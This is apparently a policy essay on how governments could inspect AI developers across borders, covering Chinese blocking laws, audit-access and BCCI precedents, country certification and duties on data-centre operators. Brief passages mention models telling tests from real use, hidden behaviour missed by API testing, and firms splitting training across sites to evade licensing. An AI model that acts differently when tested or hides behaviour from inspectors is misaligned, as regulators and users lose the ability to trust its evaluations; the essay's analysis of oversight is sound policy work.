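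The Justice Ministry has publicly used Decree 835 twice, both times against EU investigations into Chinese subsidies. The first concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. EU officials searched its offices in Poland and the Netherlands in April 2024 and asked for European employees' emails, which were on the parent company's servers in China. Nuctech challenged the demand in the EU courts. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* reports that the courts have so far not accepted Chinese law as a reason to refuse. Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* reports a hearing in mid-April 2026. On 15 May the Justice Ministry forbade anyone to help with the EU's cross-border demands in the case. MOFCOM complained that the EU had also made Chinese banks provide a large amount of information "unrelated to the investigations".

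The second announcement, on 19 August, concerned the online retailer JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy. The Justice Ministry again objected to demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information in China, according to Global Times' *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026).

The Commission still approved the purchase on 3 November. It found that JD.com had received Chinese subsidies and attached conditions, which an independent trustee will monitor for ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether JD.com or its banks withheld anything. But the case shows that a Chinese company can make binding promises to a European regulator about its business in Europe even after Beijing has blocked part of the investigation.

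Neither announcement was about AI. When the United States issued its chip rule in November, the Chinese foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). Beijing does not appear to have issued a blocking order against the rule by early December. No government appears to have blocked a safety regulator's request for an AI developer's records either, so any claim about how Beijing would respond to one is a prediction.

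### Records held in China

Poplar would have a problem even without Decree 835. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. The article applies without prior announcement and, unlike the ordinary rules on sending data abroad, has no minimum amount, so handing over a single email can violate it.

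The ordinary fine is between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, it rises to as much as 5 million yuan (about $750,000), and officials can suspend the company's business or revoke its licence. They can also fine the managers responsible.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office counts as a law-enforcement body. The Chinese term for law enforcement commonly covers administrative regulators as well as the police, so a cautious lawyer would assume that the Office does.

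### A European request to Poplar

Suppose someone in Paris uses Poplar's model to attack a hospital's computers. The Commission asks for the training logs, Poplar's internal records of the incident, and access to the stronger, unreleased model that checks the released model's answers. Poplar keeps all of these in Beijing. The Commission doesn't need to ask for the released model's weights, because Poplar has already published them.

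| What Poplar does | Main risk in Europe | Main risk in China |
|---|---|---|
| Asks Beijing for approval and waits | A fine if the answer comes too late | Little |
| Sends the records without approval | Little | A fine of up to 5 million yuan, suspension or loss of its licence |
| Refuses | A fine of up to about $18 million and limits on its model | Little |
| Sends copies it already keeps outside China | Little, if they are complete | Uncertain, especially if Beijing has blocked the request |
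| Stops selling in Europe | A fine for not answering the earlier request | Little |

The maximum European fine is about 24 times the maximum under Article 36, but Poplar would probably still obey the Chinese government. Its managers live in China, and officials there could close the business or, if Poplar defied a prohibition order, stop the managers from leaving the country. Banyan's founders live in Singapore and would have more freedom to refuse, but they would risk trouble on their monthly visits to Beijing.

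Poplar's best chance of satisfying both governments is to keep records outside China before a dispute arises. European law already requires its representative to keep technical records in Europe. Poplar could also leave the original training logs in Malaysia, where it trained the model, because Article 36 covers only data stored in China. Once a complete copy is abroad, Chinese officials can punish Poplar for sharing it but may be unable to stop the Commission from getting it. This works less well for the incident records, which the engineers in Beijing would write afterwards. Moving detailed technical records out of Beijing could also require an export licence under China's draft technology controls.

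The unreleased model is a harder case. Poplar could keep the weights in Beijing and let officials question the model over the internet. The answers would be new text rather than stored records, so Poplar could argue that Article 36 doesn't apply. But officials could still miss hidden behaviour, as they could when testing Banyan's model through an API.

The Commission can also improve its chances by asking for less. In both announcements, China objected to the breadth of the EU's demands. The Justice Ministry would find it harder to call a request for one incident report unnecessary than one for a year of engineers' emails. The report would concern harm in Paris from a model sold in Paris, so Europe's connection to the case would be obvious. Chinese officials could still refuse because the report revealed valuable technology, but they would have to consider whether protecting it was worth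 losing Poplar's European business.

If Poplar refused, the Commission could assume the worst. Geopolitechs explains that it has long done this in trade cases. In an investigation of Chinese paper makers around 2010, Chinese banks did not hand over all their loan files, so the Commission used higher interest rates from elsewhere as a benchmark and concluded that the companies had received subsidies. The companies sued and lost. A safety regulator could likewise treat a missing test as a failed one and keep the model off the market. But it would have no outside benchmark for what went wrong in Poplar's training, so that assumption would not help anyone fix the model or warn its other users.

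### The compulsion defence in American courts

An American request would raise the same problem. Suppose Poplar had trained a model large enough to fall under California's SB 53, and the state's attorney general sued it over a false safety report and asked for its logs. Poplar could tell the judge that Chinese law prevented it from handing them over. Lawyers call this defense foreign state compulsion. Mei (2026) says in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that neither EU nor Chinese law has an equivalent doctrine.

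American judges can order a company to produce documents even if that would break foreign law. The Supreme Court decided this in 1987 in a case involving the French aircraft maker Aérospatiale. Judges are supposed to weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, whether the information is available another way, and the interests of both countries. In practice they have usually ordered disclosure, according to Geopolitechs.

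The foreign law matters more when the judge decides on a penalty. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that a trial judge should not have dismissed a company's case for failing to produce Swiss bank records, because the company had tried in good faith to comply and faced prosecution in Switzerland if it handed them over. Under the 2018 *Restatement*, a court may similarly excuse a violation or reduce the penalty if the company is likely to suffer severely for disobeying the foreign state and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. Poplar would have a better case if it had applied for Chinese approval immediately and offered the attorney general other evidence, but a bad one if it had moved its logs to Beijing after the incident.

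Chinese defendants have both won and lost with such arguments. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a verdict of about $147 million against Chinese vitamin C exporters because Chinese law had required them to fix prices. But in 2019 another appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that withheld records from an investigation into North Korean sanctions evasion. A year of such fines would cost Poplar about $18 million, roughly as much as the largest European fine it could face.

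### A Chinese request for American records

Suppose Banyan offers its chatbot to the public in Shanghai, and the Chinese internet regulator asks for test results and user conversations stored in San Francisco. China's rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections. In Decree 835, China also claims the right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate connection" with China.

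The United States has no general counterpart to Article 36. Banyan could usually give Chinese officials its own test results, provided they contained no technology under export control. The conversations may be harder to hand over. A 1986 American law generally stops companies that carry or store messages for the public from giving the contents directly to a foreign government, unless that government has a special agreement with the United States. China has no such agreement. It is not settled how far the law covers chatbot conversations, and the bulk-data rule might also restrict sharing some of them.

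If Banyan refused, Chinese officials could block the chatbot and question its engineers in Beijing. For now, a Chinese safety inspector could probably get test results from San Francisco more easily than an American inspector could get them from Beijing. Congress could change this by passing its own version of Article 36, but then each government would be keeping safety records from the other.

### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit files

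The closest precedent for a safety inspection in China comes from accounting. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. But for years Chinese authorities, citing secrecy and sovereignty, kept the board's inspectors from seeing the working papers that show what auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong checked.

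American officials first put pressure on the auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers from fraud investigations, and each paid $500,000 in 2015 to settle it. The settlement didn't give inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board regular access, which the auditors could not grant without Beijing's permission.

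In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed a law to ban trading in a company's shares if the US audit oversight board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years.

The threat worked, and in August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Inspectors could choose which audits to examine, read the complete files and interview the auditors' staff. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time.

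The first reports, published in May 2023, covered eight audits, four by KPMG's firm in mainland China and four by PwC's in Hong Kong. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of them, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. The companies' accounts may still have been correct. If China obstructs the board again, the board can withdraw its finding of full access, which would revive the threat of a trading ban.

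The audit law succeeded partly because Congress put the pressure on the Chinese government. No company could satisfy the law on its own, and well over a hundred stood to lose their American listings if Beijing did nothing. The AI Act's fines, by contrast, fall on individual developers, which may be unable to comply. Legislators could model a safety law on the audit law, so that all Chinese developers would lose access to a market if Beijing kept inspectors out. But Beijing would have less to lose than it did with the New York listings, because legislators could not take back model weights that people had already downloaded.

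It also helped that the most sensitive companies could leave. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would give up their New York listings. This probably made it easier for Beijing to open the remaining companies' files. In AI, the developers with the most sensitive records often have the most capable models, so an agreement that let them leave would lose much of its value.

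Experienced inspectors could also tell when something was missing, because auditors follow detailed standards and must keep a file for each audit. AI developers have no comparable standard for what a training log should contain or how much testing is enough. They also keep their own records, whereas the audit files belonged to accounting firms with international reputations to protect.

The board waited 20 years for full access, and a delay like that would be harder to accept for AI. An old audit file can still reveal fraud, but a model's training logs may be of little use after a year, when the developer has replaced the model and anyone it could harm has already been exposed to it for months.

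AI regulators could copy one part of the audit arrangement, the use of Hong Kong as an inspection site. Inspectors could read training logs and test a model there under the supervision of Chinese officials, without taking the weights away. Beijing would have to approve this, as it did the audit inspections, which it agreed to only after Congress had set a deadline.

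## What arrangement could bind a firm that no single state controls?

The audit agreement required only two governments, and it covered companies that wanted to keep their American listings. Banyan would be harder to bind. No single government can inspect all of its sites, which include a headquarters in Singapore, a laboratory in Beijing and any data centre it rents in Malaysia, so several governments would have to divide the work. They could admit AI products only from countries with approved regulators, put one regulator in charge of the whole firm, each enforce similar national rules, or make the owners of the chips check their customers.

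### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries instead of firms. A country would get a certificate if its laws met a shared minimum standard and its regulator could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law would allow this, because countries may restrict trade to protect safety or essential security as long as the restrictions aren't disguised protectionism.

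National regulators would still inspect the firms. Chinese officials would examine Poplar and American officials would examine OpenAI, while the international body would check how well they did so. A country with too few experts could ask the body to inspect its firms directly.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the UN's aviation agency, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator doesn't. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Aircraft also improved enormously over that period, so the standards explain only part of the decline.

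In one version of the proposal, a country would have to write the import ban into its own law before it could get a certificate. Governments are usually reluctant to punish a trading partner and would rather another country did it. Under this version, the ban would apply automatically, and a government that wanted to exempt a partner would risk losing its own certificate. But the scheme could fail if a few large markets left.

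A model is much harder to stop at the border than a plane, and a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used Qwen to design a pump. Regulators could make manufacturers keep records of the AI they use, much as timber companies trace wood back to certified forests, but a false record would be hard to disprove.

Countries would also struggle to agree on who passes. A strict examiner might currently fail both the United States, because it has no federal AI law, and China, because its assessments mostly cover content. Trager and colleagues suggest giving the countries with the most advanced AI more say on the body's board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. This might persuade Washington and Beijing to join, but each could then try to influence the other's certification.

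### BCCI and the lead supervisor

Banking regulators try to put one authority in charge of each international group. They made this a minimum standard after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), whose corporate structure was rather like Banyan's.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) opened in 1972 and had more than 400 branches in 78 countries a decade later. Its managers ran it from London, but its holding company was in Luxembourg and its main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands. Separate auditors checked the Luxembourg and Cayman businesses. According to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a US Senate report from December 1992, this structure left nobody responsible for the whole group. About 98% of its activities were outside the jurisdiction of Luxembourg's regulator. The Cayman authorities did not regulate the banks they licensed,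 and the Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank that other countries should supervise.

In 1985 Luxembourg suggested that BCCI set up a separate British company, which would have let the Bank of England lead its supervision. The Bank of England discouraged the idea. That December its examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices, and one wrote in a memo afterwards of being "absolutely certain" that the real head office was there. In the same memo, the examiner proposed offering BCCI a better legal status for its British branches if it moved its headquarters staff out of Britain.

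Regulators from several countries then formed a "college" to supervise BCCI together, and it first met in 1988. They heard about enormous loans to a few customers but set no deadline for reducing them. When they discussed inviting more countries, perhaps including the United States, a senior BCCI executive objected that the group would become unmanageable. BCCI secretly owned American banks through front men, and American officials would have recognised some of the loans.

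In April 1990 the auditor Price Waterhouse told the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England kept this quiet while the government of Abu Dhabi tried to rescue BCCI, and let BCCI move its headquarters, officers and records to Abu Dhabi. It also withheld information from the Federal Reserve, delaying a full American investigation by about eight months. On 5 July 1991 the Bank of England led regulators in closing BCCI worldwide. By then Price Waterhouse had reported fraud on a significant scale, and a Manhattan prosecutor was about to indict BCCI. Abu Dhabi later kept many of the records and 18 important witnesses from American investigators.

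Sharing information was therefore not enough. By early 1990 several regulators knew that BCCI was in serious trouble, but none wanted to be responsible for a bank that might collapse. The Manhattan prosecutor, who had no duty to keep the bank in business, did more than any of them to expose it.

A year after the closure, the Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out what banking regulators from leading economies would expect of each other:

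- A capable home regulator supervises the whole group, using information about its worldwide business.
- Regulators in the home country and the new country both agree before a bank opens there.
- The home regulator can gather information from the bank's foreign offices.
- A country can restrict a bank or keep it out if these standards are not met.

Under the Basle Committee's minimum standards, a country can still admit a bank with a weak home regulator, but it then has to supervise the local business itself. The committee set no standard for sharing information and largely left regulators to decide case by case. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the new rules did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The committee's report *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* proposed solutions to difficulties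 in applying the standards, and banking supervisors from 140 countries endorsed the report's principles in 1996.

Singapore would be the natural lead supervisor for Banyan. Its officials could demand the whole group's accounts, training plans and test results, and European officials could bar Banyan's models until Singapore approved them. If Banyan spent $100 million on computing that could not be traced to any of its declared models, the supervisor could ask what the money was for.

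But Chinese law could stop the Beijing laboratory from sending its records to Singapore. Singapore might also be as reluctant as the Bank of England to take the blame for a firm that does most of its work elsewhere. Poplar's lead supervisor would be in Beijing, so European officials would have to trust a Chinese regulator to warn them of dangers in a leading Chinese model.

### National rules side by side

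Countries could instead enforce their own rules on whatever part of a firm they can reach, and agree only on common tests and a common form for reporting incidents. This arrangement requires the least trust and already exists in part. Europe, California and China have their own rules, and British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together.

Suppose Banyan's agent deleted patient records at a hospital in Ohio. Banyan could send the same report to every country where it sold the agent, stating the model version, what the agent had done, which safeguards had failed and who else had the weights. Officials in Paris could then restrict the agent even if officials in Beijing did nothing. The main weakness is that officials would know only what Banyan chose to report, unless someone else noticed the accident.

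In September 2026 Washington and Beijing took a small step towards sharing such reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. The two sides proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the AI talks were part of wider trade consultations.

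Presidents Trump and Xi then held a two-day summit in Washington that ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). On 25 and 26 September, however, the two governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology super intelligence. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

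A near accident may have encouraged the New York talks between the United States and China. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (王智远, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN report about the war with Iran. An American military analyst used a chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. CNN published the story two days before the talks, but neither government has publicly connected the two.

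The arrangement is still vague. According to 王智远, Bessent leads for the United States, but China had not said who would run its end of the channel. The two sides also had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Export controls on chips were not on the agenda. The next talks were due in Shenzhen in November. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

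As announced, the channel connects governments and gives companies no duties. Bessent has said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But most of those models belong to companies, and a government can report only the incidents it knows about. Even the incident reports that California requires go to a state office, not the Treasury.

It is also unclear which government would warn others about Banyan. If its agent attacked a power company, Washington might expect Beijing to send the warning because Banyan's engineers are there. Beijing might reply that Banyan is a Singaporean company. Regulators passed responsibility for BCCI to one another in much the same way.

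### Duties on the owners of the chips

Trager and colleagues also suggest that countries license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. To keep its licence, an operator would have to:

- account for all the chips it buys;
- protect customers' models from theft;
- refuse to serve unlicensed AI developers;
- report customers who train large models or use them for risky purposes.

A register giving each chip an identification number would help officials find chips that an operator had not declared. Developers would need a licence for large models. The proposal's example threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the one in the EU's AI Act.

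The November remote-access rule already requires chip suppliers to ask who will use a foreign data centre. A similar rule for safety would cover large customers from every country, and a report would lead to a test of the model instead of a refusal to supply chips.

The operator could estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's code, because it knows how many chips the customer has rented and for how long. At 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 88 days to perform the 3 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Poplar's model. An operator would surely notice a customer keeping that many chips busy for three months. A regulator could therefore learn about the model before its release, or even if Poplar never released it. Laws based on supply often fail to give regulators this information.

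However, the operator would see how much computing Poplar used, but not the model. It might struggle to tell whether Poplar was training something new or running a popular chatbot, and it wouldn't know whether the model was dangerous. Poplar could also split its work among five data centres with 900 chips each, so none needed a licence. If it could connect them efficiently, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week. Regulators could count linked sites together, as the November rule does, but only if they discovered the link.

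Some suppliers also compete with their customers. If Alibaba had to monitor its cloud customer MiniMax closely, for example, it could learn useful things about a rival. The law would have to limit what operators collect and bar them from sharing it with their own model developers.

### If Washington or Beijing stays out

The table shows how each design would work if one of the two governments refused to take part, and whether a firm could comply on paper while training its strongest model elsewhere.

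| Design | If China or the United States stays out | Could a firm comply on paper and train elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Certified countries | Members can still close their markets to the outsider | Yes, unless regulators trace where it trained each model |
| Lead supervisor | Other regulators can refuse the firm entry but may not see its records in that country | Less easily, because the supervisor sees the whole group's spending |
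| National rules side by side | Other countries keep enforcing their own rules | Yes, especially with a model it never sells |
| Duties on chip owners | The duties still apply in participating countries | Yes, if it can get enough chips in a country without them |

Whether certification works depends heavily on which country refuses to join. If China stayed out, members would have to ban products made with Qwen or Kimi. That would be awkward for European companies that use them, such as Siemens, but Europe could probably manage. If the United States stayed out, Europe would have to ban products made with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Few European governments would do that, so Washington would have little reason to fear a ban.

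Trager and colleagues point out that a smaller group of friendly countries could start sooner and would share information more readily. But other countries would have less reason to respect its standards. A group without China would also have no inspectors in Poplar's offices or Banyan's laboratory.

Poplar could cheat by opening a small office in a certified country, giving it a model trained in Beijing, and presenting the model as the office's own work. Supplier records would be the best way to catch this. A developer that claims to have trained a large model in Singapore should be able to show which company rented it the chips, and the regulator could check with that company. Certification therefore looks much stronger when the standard includes duties on data centres, as it does in the 2023 proposal.

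A lead supervisor could use company accounts to find hidden training, but only for companies it knew were part of the group. Poplar could pay a friend to own the company that rented the chips, as BCCI used front men to own banks. Supplier duties would help here too, because an operator that had to identify the people behind each customer might discover the arrangement.

Supplier duties are limited by where developers need chips, while certification is limited by where they sell. If Poplar can train its next model on Chinese chips in Shanghai, nobody will learn anything about that model from a Malaysian licence. European officials would then have to rely on the records they could demand when Poplar sold the model, or test the finished model themselves.

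### The case against coordinating

Coordination can be slow and expensive. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the main aviation treaty in about a month, but the Basle Committee of bank supervisors published its first principles in 1975 and was still dealing with problems in applying them two decades later. AI regulators may be in a position more like the bank supervisors', because they disagree about what to test and have few experts to do it. Certification could also penalize careful firms for their governments' failures, since a developer in an uncertified country might lose its foreign customers even if it tested its models thoroughly.

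A single standard would leave less room for experiments, so a bad choice would be harder to recognise. Europe and California, for example, have set different computing thresholds, and researchers may be able to compare the results in a few years. Shared tests have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. If every regulator used the same test and a model recognised it, they could all miss the same danger. Countries could reduce this risk by agreeing on a minimum and adding their own unpublished tests.

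The strongest objection is probably that inspectors could leak secrets or spy. Some countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn about nuclear technology. If an inspector leaked a method that made AI training ten times as efficient, a rival could train a $100 million model for $10 million. Washington and Beijing already suspect each other of this kind of theft. On 8 September, less than three weeks before the two governments announced their dialogue, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation.

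Trager and colleagues would limit leaks by leaving inspections to each country's own regulator. Governments could also brief a few trusted officials in private, as they do when sharing intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency, or recommend a standard without revealing the research behind it. But the less a regulator reveals, the more its foreign counterparts have to trust it. The Bank of England had its own reasons for not telling the Federal Reserve about BCCI's problems, and a government might similarly protect a leading AI company.

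This objection is much stronger against sharing weights and training methods than against sharing test results. If the United States learns that Poplar's model refused to help with a biological weapon, it learns almost nothing about how Poplar trained the model. Some promises need no inspectors, though they are hard to verify. For example, AsiaOne notes that the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

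Incident reports are only partly safe to share. If an American model broke into a power company's network, a report explaining exactly how would help China protect its own power companies, but it would also help Chinese hackers attack any American company with the same fault. The United States could immediately warn Beijing and name the affected software, but withhold the method until American companies had fixed the fault.
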